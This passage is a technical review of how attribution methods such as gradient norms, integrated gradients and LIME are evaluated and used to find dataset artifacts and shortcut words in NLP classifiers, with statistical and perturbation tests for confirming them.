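The signs of the scores may explain part of the disagreement. A word that counts strongly against the predicted label can have the largest gradient norm and also the lowest signed score. Both results would then be correct, because the norm measures only the size of a word's effect, while the signed score also includes its direction.

Methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means the same ranking, and 0 means no relation. When two methods disagree, the paper recommends first checking that both explain the same output and score the same units. For example, LIME scores whole words, while gradient methods score tokens, and BERT splits many words into several tokens.

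Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are faithful either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution scores for a language model's internal features with the measured effects of changing those features. For a linear classifier, SHAP and integrated gradients gave the same results, but their scores correlated at only 0.26 with the size of the effects and about zero with their direction.

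Comparisons with human highlights don't settle which method to use. Mihaila and colleagues found that integrated gradients matched human annotators better than LIME did on film reviews (0.665 against 0.510), but *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (2025) found LIME closest to the annotators on both of its datasets. Even if the studies agreed, they would only show which method's highlights are more plausible to people.

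### A test with planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues proposed a test in which the right answer is known. They took examples from a real dataset, inserted artificial tokens such as "#0" and "#1" that did not occur in the original data, and set the labels by a rule about these tokens. They then trained a model on the original data plus the new examples, which made the dataset 20% larger. They used three rules:

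- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a further special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** the text contains both "#0" and "#1", and the one that comes first determines the label.

The two-token rules imitate real shortcuts such as the rating "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" alone does not indicate a negative review. Bastings and colleagues also inserted single tokens into some original examples without changing the labels, to keep the model from relying on one token of a pair.

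Before testing any highlights, they checked that the model had learned the rule, using a test set in which every example contained the shortcut. The BERT models trained on the mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of this test set correctly, while models trained only on the original data got 50%, which is chance. Nothing else in these texts indicated the label, so the planted tokens must have determined the predictions. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell by no more than 0.6 points on average.

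A faithful method should then rank the planted tokens at the top. Precision at k measures how often it does:

precision at k = average over examples of ( planted tokens among the k highest-scoring tokens ) / k

Here k is the number of planted tokens in the rule, so it is 1 for single-token rules and 2 for the other rules. With k = 2, a method that always finds only one of the two tokens scores 0.5.

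The table shows the lowest and highest precision across three datasets: SST2 (short film reviews), IMDB (film reviews about ten times as long) and Toxicity (Wikipedia comments). Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
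|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.79–0.95 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.70–0.99 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.88 | 0.71–0.81 |
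| LIME, 3,000 samples, unknown-word token | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

On BERT, the gradient norm was the best method for both kinds of two-token shortcut, although researchers often dismiss it as too simple. On the LSTM, it typically found only one of the two tokens. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. LIME was nearly perfect at finding single-token shortcuts on both models but less reliable for pairs.

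A method can have high precision and still rank one of the planted tokens very low. Bastings and colleagues measured how far down the ranking a reader must go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. For a token in context in IMDB reviews, this was rank 2 for the gradient norm on BERT and rank 97 for LIME, even though LIME's precision was 0.77. Someone who looks only at LIME's top ten words could see one of the tokens and wrongly conclude that the model relies on that word alone.

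### Settings that change the result

How a user turns the gradient into a score can matter more than the choice of method. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the gradient's entries instead of taking their norm, precision for single planted tokens on BERT fell from 0.99 to about 0.41, probably because positive and negative entries cancel out. They think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used averages, found such tokens in film reviews only 12% to 13% of the time.

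Users also have to decide whether to explain the probability or the logit, which is the model's raw score before it becomes a probability. With two labels, the choice makes almost no difference to a single gradient, because switching multiplies every token's gradient by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. For integrated gradients, that number varies along the path from the baseline to the input, so the ranking can change. On BERT with a mask baseline, precision for single tokens in SST2 was 0.71 with logits and 0.48 with probabilities. NLI has three labels, and the probability of each depends on all three logits, so the choice can affect even a single gradient.

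The baseline is the most important setting for integrated gradients. For single tokens in IMDB reviews, precision on BERT was 0.99 with BERT's mask token as the baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with the padding token. Using 1,000 points along the path instead of 100 hardly helped. The zero baseline gave the same precision as gradient times input, as the table shows. This is probably because BERT rescales its embeddings before using them, so shrinking them all towards zero changes little and the points along the path add no new information.

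LIME's precision depends on what replaces the deleted words. With 3,000 samples, its precision on BERT for the token-in-context shortcut in SST2 was 0.88 with BERT's unknown-word token, 0.62 with the mask token and 0.63 when the words were simply removed. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown-word token works better because it appears in training on the task, whereas the mask token appears only in pretraining. The unknown-word token isn't always better, since removal did better on the LSTM for the same kind of shortcut in the Toxicity data (0.96 against 0.85). LIME's own placeholder, "UNKWORDZ", is not BERT's unknown-word token, so users have to set the replacement themselves.

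LIME needed about 1,000 samples. On BERT, its precision for ordered pairs in IMDB reviews was 0.44 with 100 samples, 0.70 with 1,000 and 0.71 with 3,000. Burger and colleagues found that explanations of IMDB reviews kept changing noticeably up to about 4,000 samples. A strong shortcut can therefore reach the top of the ranking well before the rest is stable.

### Weaker shortcuts

The planted tokens were easy to detect because they perfectly determined the label and had no meaning. A word such as "nobody" is only a partial clue, and it also has a legitimate role in the task. Each published figure comes from a single training run.

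Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, tested a subtler case with the language model GPT-2. They changed actors' names in film reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. Planting the names in 0.3% of the training reviews was enough to create a strong shortcut. Average accuracy was 77% on reviews with their original names and fell by 33 points when the planted name was associated with the wrong label.

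They then checked whether the planted name received higher scores than a random name in the same 1,000 reviews. LIME, with 3,000 queries per review, separated the two better than integrated gradients and about as well as their method, which traces information about the label through the model's attention heads and needs only one forward pass. Their method left a wider gap between the scores of planted and random names, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off when the shortcut is unknown. They did not test the gradient norm.

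### Larger models

Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, asked whether LIME becomes less useful as models grow. They applied LIME to four versions of DeBERTaV3, a successor to BERT, with between 22 and 304 million parameters, and explained 100 predictions on each of three datasets. They measured faithfulness by comprehensiveness, which is how much removing the highest-scoring words lowers the probability of the predicted label. Comprehensiveness was highest for the largest model on every dataset, and on e-SNLI it rose from 0.726 for the smallest model to 0.778 for the largest. The explanations' agreement with human highlights did not improve with model size.

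Heyen and colleagues see this as a sign that LIME's explanations increasingly diverge from the models' reasoning. But agreement with people measures plausibility, so it could stay flat even if every highlight were faithful. The rise in comprehensiveness is also weak evidence. On the two NLI datasets, the difference between the smallest and largest model was less than twice its standard error, and a more confident model's predicted probability can fall further when words are removed. Heyen and colleagues also point out that the measure suits neutral pairs badly, because they often stay neutral when words are missing.

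*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) reports a test much like the one with planted shortcuts, run on six generative models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt contained at least ten worked examples, followed by a question. All but one of the examples fitted two rules, and the remaining one showed which rule was right. For instance, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling their number, but turning "vvv" into "vvvvv" can only mean adding two. A good attribution method should give that example a high score.

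The gradient norm usually beat gradient times input, and integrated gradients was the worst of the three on all the tasks. Gradient methods also tended to do worse on larger models. Removing each example in turn and measuring the change in the output worked best overall, but on four of the five rule-learning tasks with Gemma-2-2B it ranked the deciding example first only 50% to 56% of the time. The model had a default rule for each task, and when that rule was correct, it could answer without the deciding example, so removing that example changed the output little and gave it a low score. The same could happen in NLI if a model predicts contradiction by default, since deleting "nobody" would not change the prediction. Ye and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP.

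Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested gradient and attention methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They found a flaw in an existing faithfulness measure, which removes words at random according to their scores and so keeps more of the text for methods with higher scores overall. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and gradient methods about 20, which made the random scores look more faithful. When Huang and Chan made every method keep the same share of words, no method was clearly best at finding words that were sufficient for the prediction. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. This is discouraging for highlights of three or four words, though Huang and Chan note that the models may have needed the context.

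Two other results suggest caution about integrated gradients and about relying on a single method. Pramanik and colleagues put an irrelevant story before the passage that answered a question, and integrated gradients gave more weight to the story in all four models they tested. This is weak evidence, because many of their scores for other methods lie outside the range their own definition allows. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models to write explanations that depend on the same input words as their answers. The improvement held on new kinds of questions but disappeared when they measured it with a different attribution method.

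Models that write out their reasoning before answering cause another problem, because an input word can affect the answer through that reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traced these indirect effects in Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 8 billion parameters. Tracing them was more faithful than scoring the input directly in all 40 comparisons on two datasets, by 11% on average.

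The results on older models therefore only partly carry over to newer ones. Integrated gradients was unreliable on BERT and in most of the later tests, and the gradient norm still compares well with more complex gradient methods. But the gradient norm's near-perfect precision on BERT has not been matched on large generative models. None of these studies ran the planted-shortcut test with LIME on a model larger than GPT-2.

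### Which method to use

| Situation | Method to try first | Reason and main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-style classifier, weights available | Gradient L2 norm | Best at finding planted shortcuts and very cheap; does not show which label a word supports |
| LSTM classifier, weights available | Integrated gradients | Better than the gradient norm at finding both tokens of a pair; needs a suitable baseline |
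| Classifier that returns only probabilities | LIME with at least 1,000 samples | Finds single-token shortcuts reliably; can miss one word of a pair |
| Scores must add up to the model's output | KernelSHAP | Guaranteed by definition; expensive, and Bastings and colleagues did not test it |
| Open-weight generative model | Gradient norm, checked by removing words | Often the best gradient method; less accurate on larger models |
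| Model that reasons before answering | Attribution traced through the reasoning | More faithful than direct attribution; requires more computation |

For a generative model, the user also has to choose which output to explain. Ye and colleagues explained the difference in probability between the model's answer and one specific alternative. In NLI, this would show why a model answered "contradiction" rather than "entailment", while leaving out words that only make it more likely to give any label.

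A BERT-sized classifier trained on a dataset can reveal many of its artifacts, since artifacts are a property of the data, and the gradient norm has worked well on models of this size. Showing that a particular large model relies on those artifacts still requires tests on that model. In both cases, users should first plant a shortcut in a copy of the training data, preferably an ordinary word that predicts the label only most of the time. If the method can't find the planted shortcut, there is little reason to trust it when it finds nothing in the original data.

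## From single highlights to a suspected artifact

In the newsgroup example from the LIME paper, a single highlight showed only that the classifier of atheist and Christian posts had used "Posting" and two other odd words in one prediction. The evidence about the dataset came from counting how often "Posting" occurs in each class. Removing the header lines does not solve the problem, because the classifier then uses the names of frequent posters.

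Ribeiro and colleagues tested the classifier on 1,638 web pages about the two topics, half for each class. It got 57.3% right, little better than guessing. A second version, trained after people had deleted many of the suspicious words, got 69.0%. The second version scored lower on the newsgroups' own test set, 88.6% against 94.0%, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have kept the model that did worse on the web pages.

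"Posting" at least looks out of place, but a highlight can also mark a reasonable word, such as "not" in a contradiction. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022) point out in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* that only further examples with that word can then show whether the model relies on it regardless of context.

An artifact is a correlation across a dataset, so finding one requires many highlights. The usual procedure has five steps:

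1. Choose a set of texts, either an ordinary validation set or a smaller set of difficult examples.
2. Compute a highlight for the model's prediction on each text.
3. Pool the top words of all the highlights into one list.
4. Remove the words that a competent reader would also use to do the task.
5. Treat the remaining words as suspects and test them on the model.

### Submodular pick

Nobody can read thousands of highlights, so Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a way to select a few that together show as much as possible. Their method, submodular pick, starts from a matrix W with one row for each text and one column for each word. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the absolute value of LIME's score for word j in text i, or zero if the word is not in the explanation. The importance of a word over the whole set is

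Iⱼ = √( Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ )

The coverage of a selection V is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of its explanations:

c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ, over the words j with Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some text i in V

The user decides how many explanations to read, and the method looks for the selection of that size with the highest coverage. Finding the best selection is computationally hard (NP-hard), so the method uses a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the text that raises coverage most. Coverage is submodular, meaning that the gain from adding a text never increases as the selection grows. Because of this, the greedy selection always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible coverage.

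The table shows an invented example with five posts, in which "Jansen" is the name of a frequent poster.

| Post | "Posting" | "Host" | "God" | "church" | "Jansen" | Coverage of this post alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.3 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
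| Importance of the word | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | |

The algorithm picks post A first, because its three words have a total importance of 2.3. Posts B and C then add nothing, since A already shows all their words. Post D would add "church", with an importance of 0.5, and post E would add "Jansen", with 0.4, so the algorithm picks D next. A user who reads two explanations sees "Posting" and "Host" but not "Jansen". Submodular pick favours words that matter in many texts, so a rare artifact may appear too late for anyone to read it.

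Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME with simulated users. They added ten meaningless features to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature was twice as common in one class as in the other, and in the test data it was equally common in both. They then trained pairs of classifiers that were almost equally accurate on the validation data but at least 5 points apart on the test data. The simulated user read a few explanations, distrusted every meaningless feature that appeared in them, and chose a classifier. LIME with submodular pick led to the right choice most often, and its advantage over selecting texts at random was largest when the user read only a few. However, the simulated users recognised every artifact they saw, which real people may not do.

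The method saves reading time but not computation, because it needs a LIME explanation for every text before it can select any, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes.

### Pooling the scores

A user can combine all the highlights into a ranking of words instead of selecting some to read. The ranking depends heavily on how they combine the scores. Adding up the scores favours frequent words such as "the", because their small, noisy scores accumulate over thousands of texts. Averaging favours rare words, because a word that occurs once and happens to score highly keeps that score as its average.

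*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) compared several formulas using anchors. A word is an anchor in a text if the classifier usually keeps its prediction when that word stays and a language model randomly replaces other words. Let A⁺ be the number of times a word is an anchor for a class, and A⁻ the number of times it occurs in texts of that class without being one. The table shows some of the top words for genuine toy reviews, from a model that detects spam.

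| Formula | Top words |
|---|---|
| √A⁺, following Ribeiro and colleagues | not, but, it, the, disappointment, to |
| A⁺ / (A⁺ + A⁻), the average | narrower, tipping, expanding, mouths, stains |
| 2 × share of all anchors − share of all non-anchors | not, but, disappointment, broke, small, it |

The last formula is Mor and colleagues' own, at the setting they used. If "the" makes up 3% of all anchors and 6% of all non-anchors, it scores zero. A word that occurs only once also scores close to zero, because it is a tiny share of either total. When they deleted the top words and measured how far the model's confidence fell, the average did worst, and the square root did about as well as their own formula. Their preference for their own formula therefore rests mostly on how useful the lists look.

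They also removed stop words (very common words such as "the") and words that occurred fewer than five times. Removing the rare words does little harm, since they can't account for much of a model's accuracy. But removing stop words risks hiding artifacts. Standard stop-word lists often include "no", "some", "most" and "because", all of which help predict labels in MultiNLI.

Pooling over a whole dataset can also hide a word that matters only in one kind of text. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) pooled highlights separately for each dialogue act (what an utterance does, such as asking or thanking). The resulting words affected individual predictions more than words pooled over all dialogues did. In NLI, it makes sense to pool separately for each predicted label, and for the premise and the hypothesis.

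Ebert and colleagues went further and derived the groups from the highlights. They represented each text by its five highest-scoring tokens, scored by gradient norm on BERT, and grouped similar texts with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Among 2,500 film reviews that the model had classified as negative, one of five clusters had "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2" as its top terms. In this cluster, 98% of the reviews contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", which reveals the label. The cluster included half of the 245 sampled reviews with a rating. In most of the other reviews with a rating, at most one digit was among the top five tokens.

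Word counts would probably have missed this artifact. "3" occurs in both positive and negative reviews, so its PMI with either label is low. When Ebert and colleagues clustered the reviews by PMI, the best cluster was only 12% pure. In a dataset of Wikipedia comments, highlights also revealed a group of harmless, software-generated comments that all began with "redirect talk:" and made up about 1% of the data. A model learns nothing about toxic language from these comments, but they still count as correct answers in its test score.

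### Separating suspects from task words

The top words in a pooled list are mostly ones that a model should use, such as "terrible" in film reviews. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, tried to remove these automatically. They ranked words by their average attention score in BERT, with a penalty for rare words, and then compared the ranking with one from another dataset for the same task. "Great" should rank high in reviews of both films and restaurants, while "Spielberg" should rank high only in film reviews.

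This comparison leaves some legitimate words on the list, such as "delicious", which also matters only for restaurants. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each remaining word with synonyms. If the model's accuracy hardly changed, they took the word to be legitimate and removed it from the list. "Bread" stayed. Changing it to "loaf" in a complaint about a bread container turned the prediction from negative to positive.

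Crowd workers then judged whether the top 50 words determined the sentiment of sentences that contained them. The table shows the percentage of these words that they considered shortcuts.

| Dataset | Pooled scores only | After comparing datasets | After replacing synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Yelp (mostly restaurants) | 18 | 30 | 56 |
| Amazon (kitchen products) | 78 | 100 | 100 |

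Even after all three steps, annotators judged about two thirds of the suspects for film reviews to be legitimate words, so a person still has to read the list. The perfect score for kitchen products is also debatable, because many of those words were brand names, such as "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex". If a brand makes better products, its name would also correlate with good reviews in an ideal sample, so it would not be an artifact under the definition with D and D*.

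Comparing datasets has a more serious weakness for NLI. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) object in *UNMASK* that the comparison works only if at least one dataset lacks the artifact, which is rarely true when the datasets share an annotation procedure. MultiNLI copied SNLI's procedure, so "never" would matter in both and look like a word that is relevant to the task. The synonym test can also fail if the synonym triggers the same shortcut.

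### Film ratings and hate speech

Pezeshkpour and colleagues applied pooled highlights to two datasets with word-level artifacts. They began with the ratings in film reviews, an artifact earlier researchers had discovered. They trained BERT on 5,000 reviews and explained its predictions on 100 others, all containing a rating. Reversing the ratings changed about a third of the predictions, so the model was using them.

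They then checked how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five words for a review. This happened for 64% of the reviews with gradients and 78% with integrated gradients, compared with 1.7% with random scores. They also tested six variants of training-feature attribution, which highlights words in the training examples behind a prediction. The variants ranged from 48% to 99%, and someone looking for an unknown artifact could not tell in advance which to use.

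These figures show that highlights can reveal ratings when every text contains one. The search would be harder for someone who didn't already know about the ratings. Ebert and colleagues found ratings in at least 12% of the reviews in this dataset, so a random sample of 100 would contain about 12. At a rate of 78%, about nine of those would have a number among their top words. But the numbers would differ between reviews, so each might appear only once or twice in the pooled list. Clustering helps because reviews with different ratings still share tokens such as "/" and "10".

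The second search, by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, began without a known word and used tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Earlier work had shown that models trained on such data rate tweets in African-American English as more toxic than other tweets, but not which tokens were responsible. They read the most influential training examples in full and found nothing unusual. They then pooled the highlights from tweets that the model had misclassified and removed every word in a lexicon of hate speech, since those words are relevant to the task.

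With integrated gradients, the top tokens were the full stop, "you", "@", "the", the colon and "&". With training-feature attribution, they were "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". Masking these tokens changed the prediction more often than masking random ones did, so the model depended on them.

But not all of them are clearly artifacts. "White trash" is a two-word insult, and a lexicon may not catch either word alone. "You" may be more common in real abuse, which often addresses someone directly. The punctuation marks and "the" are more likely to be artifacts, because it is hard to see why they would indicate hatred in an ideal sample. A stop-word filter would have removed "the", "you" and "is" before anyone saw them.

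### Choosing the texts

Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the construction of a useful validation set the biggest challenge for methods based on attribution. A highlight can show an artifact only if the text contains it. If an artifact occurs in a share p of the texts, a random sample of n texts contains at least one example with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The "redirect talk:" comments make up 1% of the texts, so a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. One example rarely stands out in a pooled list, so a search for artifacts this rare may need thousands of texts. The gradient norm is more practical at that scale because it takes much less computation than LIME.

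Highlights are especially useful on texts that the model gets wrong. A highlight on "nobody" is ambiguous when the hypothesis "Nobody is on the dock" contradicts its premise. If the premise says that the dock is empty, the correct label is entailment, and the shortcut of predicting contradiction from "nobody" gives the wrong answer. If the model makes that mistake, a highlight on "nobody" suggests that the shortcut caused it.

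A strong artifact produces few such mistakes in data from the same source. In the newsgroup data, "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts, but only 1% of those are in the Christian class. If the test set has the same proportions, relying on the word's presence would mislabel about two posts in every thousand. Users can look for texts from another source, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with web pages, or write difficult examples themselves. Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest that annotators could build sets of such examples while interacting with the model. But people can most easily write counterexamples to artifacts they already suspect.

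The same problem affects the evidence for these methods. Eshuijs and colleagues observe that researchers tend to test shortcut detection on shortcuts that others have already reported or that they have planted themselves. Both designs let researchers choose texts that contain the shortcut, so the success rates are probably higher than they would be in a search for an unknown one.

A user can also start from a single strange error. Ebert and colleagues sampled 200 misclassified Wikipedia comments and found 28 whose predictions made no sense to them. One was "dogs pee more than they poo", which the model classified as toxic. For each of the 28, they looked up training examples with the predicted label and similar highlights. The examples found for the dog comment used "pee" in insults, which suggests that the model reacts to the word regardless of context. This search produced a plausible reason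 for 22 of the 28 errors. Using PMI instead of highlights produced one for 20, and Ebert and colleagues say the difference may not be significant.

### Searches with language models

Recent tools use language models to interpret highlights or suggest possible artifacts. The simplest ones put the scores into words. *EvalxNLP* (2025) has a language model describe the scores for one prediction, but doesn't ask it to give its own reasons, since these might be unfaithful. The description makes a highlight easier to read but doesn't combine highlights across a dataset.

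Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, do combine them. They study language models that judge whether a text is harmful. In one example, the judge wrongly labels a question about cutting off fish heads for cooking as harmful. A second language model proposes concepts for and against this decision, and LIME finds the words that influenced it, with "cut off" counting for it and "fish" and "cooking" against. The method discards every concept that these words do not support, then merges similar concepts from many texts into a short set of rules. For one judge, the rules reproduced 71% to 98% of its decisions, depending on the dataset.

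This design may not suit a search for artifacts, because the filter discards concepts that have no matching words but does not report the words left unmatched. A word such as "Posting" supports no sensible argument about religion, so it would disappear from the summary. Someone looking for artifacts would want a list of these unmatched words.

Other tools search the texts without highlights. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) labels texts with thousands of concepts from a language model's internal activations and looks for concepts that occur together unexpectedly. In the training data for the model Tulu 3, it found a correlation between mathematics questions in a special format and the phrase "I hope it is correct" in the answer. The paper reports that this method finds unexpected correlations more reliably than asking a leading language model to look for them.

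Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model read unlabelled examples and propose surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. A suspected artifact can therefore be something other than a single word, such as a long hypothesis or high word overlap. They run each pattern on 5,000 examples and keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. In MultiNLI they kept ten, including the known patterns for negation and word overlap. In a dataset of online comments, the ten words with the highest PMI were all insults, whereas the proposed patterns covered six of the eight annotated identity groups.

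This search uses only the data, so some of the suspected artifacts it finds may not affect a model's predictions. In MultiNLI, for example, the odds of contradiction were ten times as high when the premise contained "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contained "never" or "no". But when Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa, neither model relied on this pattern.

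## Confirming that a suspected artifact is real

A highlighted word is only a suspected artifact. Counting words shows whether the word predicts the label in the data, and experiments on the model show whether the model uses it. Confirming an artifact takes both checks because their results can differ, as they did for the pattern of "always" and "never" in MultiNLI. The table shows what to do in each case.

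| Does it predict the label in the data? | Does the model use it? | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A negation in a MultiNLI hypothesis, with BERT | Judge whether the task justifies the link; if not, repair the data and train again |
| Yes | No | "Always" in the premise and "never" in the hypothesis | Record the artifact and test other models for it |
| No | Yes | "3" in film reviews, which matters in ratings such as "3 out of 10" | Look for a larger pattern that includes the word; balancing the word alone will not help |
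| No | No | A word with one high score in a noisy highlight | Drop it; if there are many such words, check the attribution method |

Evidence that one model uses a pattern doesn't show that another model does. Of the ten MultiNLI patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava tested, BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six, and the results were the same across three training runs of each model. Anyone who switches models therefore has to repeat the experiments, but can reuse the counts from the dataset.

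### Does the word predict the label?

Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Gururangan and colleagues used to find telling words in SNLI, has an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

Here p(label | word) is the share of the word's occurrences that have the label. If all labels are equally common, PMI ranks words by this share, regardless of how often they occur. Smoothing or a minimum count keeps rare words from topping the list, but there is no principled way to choose the amount of smoothing or the cut-off.

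Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a statistical test that takes both the share and the number of occurrences into account. For each word and label it computes

z = ( p̂ − p₀ ) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share to expect if the word carries no information. SNLI has three equally common labels, so p₀ is 1/3. The denominator is the standard error, which measures how far the share typically strays from p₀ by chance.

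Suppose 40% of a word's occurrences are in examples labeled "neutral", instead of the expected 33.3%. If the word occurs 100 times, the standard error is 0.047 and z is 0.067 / 0.047 = 1.4. If it occurs 2,000 times, the standard error is 0.0105 and z is 6.3. The unsmoothed PMI is log 1.2, or 0.18, in both cases.

For a single word, a z above 2.3 would be significant at the 1% level. But SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and testing each at 1% would produce about 280 false alarms even in data with no artifacts. Gardner and colleagues therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of tests and raises the z threshold to about 5. The invented word needs about 1,250 occurrences to pass this threshold, so it passes with 2,000 but not with 100. A word that always has the same label needs only about 13, or 14 under an exact binomial test, because the z formula is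 approximate for such small counts. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* found a similarly extreme case in the word pair "nobody is", which appeared only in contradictions.

The test flags many more words in SNLI than a PMI ranking would suggest. "For" and "to" have the highest z-scores for neutral, and "there" has the highest for entailment. These words are not extremely skewed toward their labels, but they occur so often that chance can't explain the skew.

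A weakness of the test is that it treats all occurrences of a word as independent. Gardner and colleagues counted every appearance separately, so a word that occurs twice in one example counts twice with the same label. A single crowd worker may also have written hundreds of hypotheses, and that person's habits can then make a word look significant. If the dataset records who wrote each hypothesis, checking the suspected word on hypotheses by other workers would rule this out.

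### Why larger datasets show more artifacts

As a dataset grows, links that arise by pure chance fade, but links that come from the writers' habits persist, because new examples from the same writers and instructions contain the same patterns. For these links, the share p̂ stays about the same while the standard error shrinks. Since z grows with the square root of n, four times as much data doubles it, and more weak links cross the threshold.

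Gardner and colleagues saw this in SNLI, where a random sample of 24% of the data had many fewer significant words than the full set. In such a sample, the invented word would occur about 480 times and its z would fall from 6.3 to 3.1, below the threshold, even though the link would be just as strong. The number of significant words is therefore a poor way to compare datasets of different sizes, unless one first draws equally large samples.

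A significant link can also be too weak to matter. A word with a share of 34% reaches the same z of 6.3 if it occurs 200,000 times, as the most common words in a large dataset do. Users should report the share along with z, or set a minimum strength as Ravuru and Srivastava did. They used the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a label with and without the feature. For "never" and contradiction in MultiNLI, the ratio is 2.86.

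### Changing the input

None of these figures show whether a model uses the word. The most direct test is to change the word and see whether the prediction changes. Reversing the film ratings was one of three such changes that Pezeshkpour and colleagues made to their 100 test reviews:

- Deleting the rating flipped 9% of the predictions.
- Inverting it, so that 9 became 1 and 3 became 7, flipped 34%.
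- Giving every positive review a 1 and every negative review a 10 flipped 38%.

The gap between 9% and 34% shows that the type of change matters. After the rating is deleted, the rest of the review usually still reveals the opinion, so the model can reach the same answer. An inverted rating contradicts the rest of the review, so the prediction shows which of the two has more influence. Deletion alone would have made the artifact look minor. But inversion may exaggerate it, because a person might also hesitate over a review that praises a film and gives it 1 out of 10.

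For the hate speech data, Pezeshkpour and colleagues replaced each suspicious token with BERT's mask token.

| Masked token | Predictions that flipped (%) |
|---|---|
| "white" | 33.3 |
| "you" | 13.6 |
| "the" | 12.7 |
| "is" | 12.5 |
| Full stop | 12.1 |
| Colon | 11.1 |
| "@" | 10.5 |
| "!" | 7.6 |
| "&" | 7.1 |
| "trash" | 5.0 |
| A random token | 1.8 |

The other figures would mean little without the control in the last row. All the suspects are well above it. PMI and the z-test also ranked "is", "trash", "the" and the full stop highly, so the answer to both questions is yes for these four.

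The control could be stricter. A tweet often contains several full stops, and masking all of them damages the text more than masking one random token does. A fairer control would mask the same number of tokens, chosen from those about as common as the suspected artifact.

Damage to the text can also push a model towards one label, whatever the missing words were. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from NLI examples and gave the rest to current language models. Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer for at least 96% of the damaged MultiNLI examples. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score over all the damaged examples before picking the highest-scoring label. On MultiNLI without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its above-chance accuracy before the correction and 49% after it. Masking one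 word does much less damage than removing every noun, but users should still check whether most of the flips go to the same label.

### Rewriting instead of masking

Ravuru and Srivastava avoided broken text by having a language model rewrite the examples. Their test has four steps:

1. Take examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label from the one it predicts. Check whether the model predicts the pattern's label more often on these than on examples without the pattern. If not, drop the pattern.
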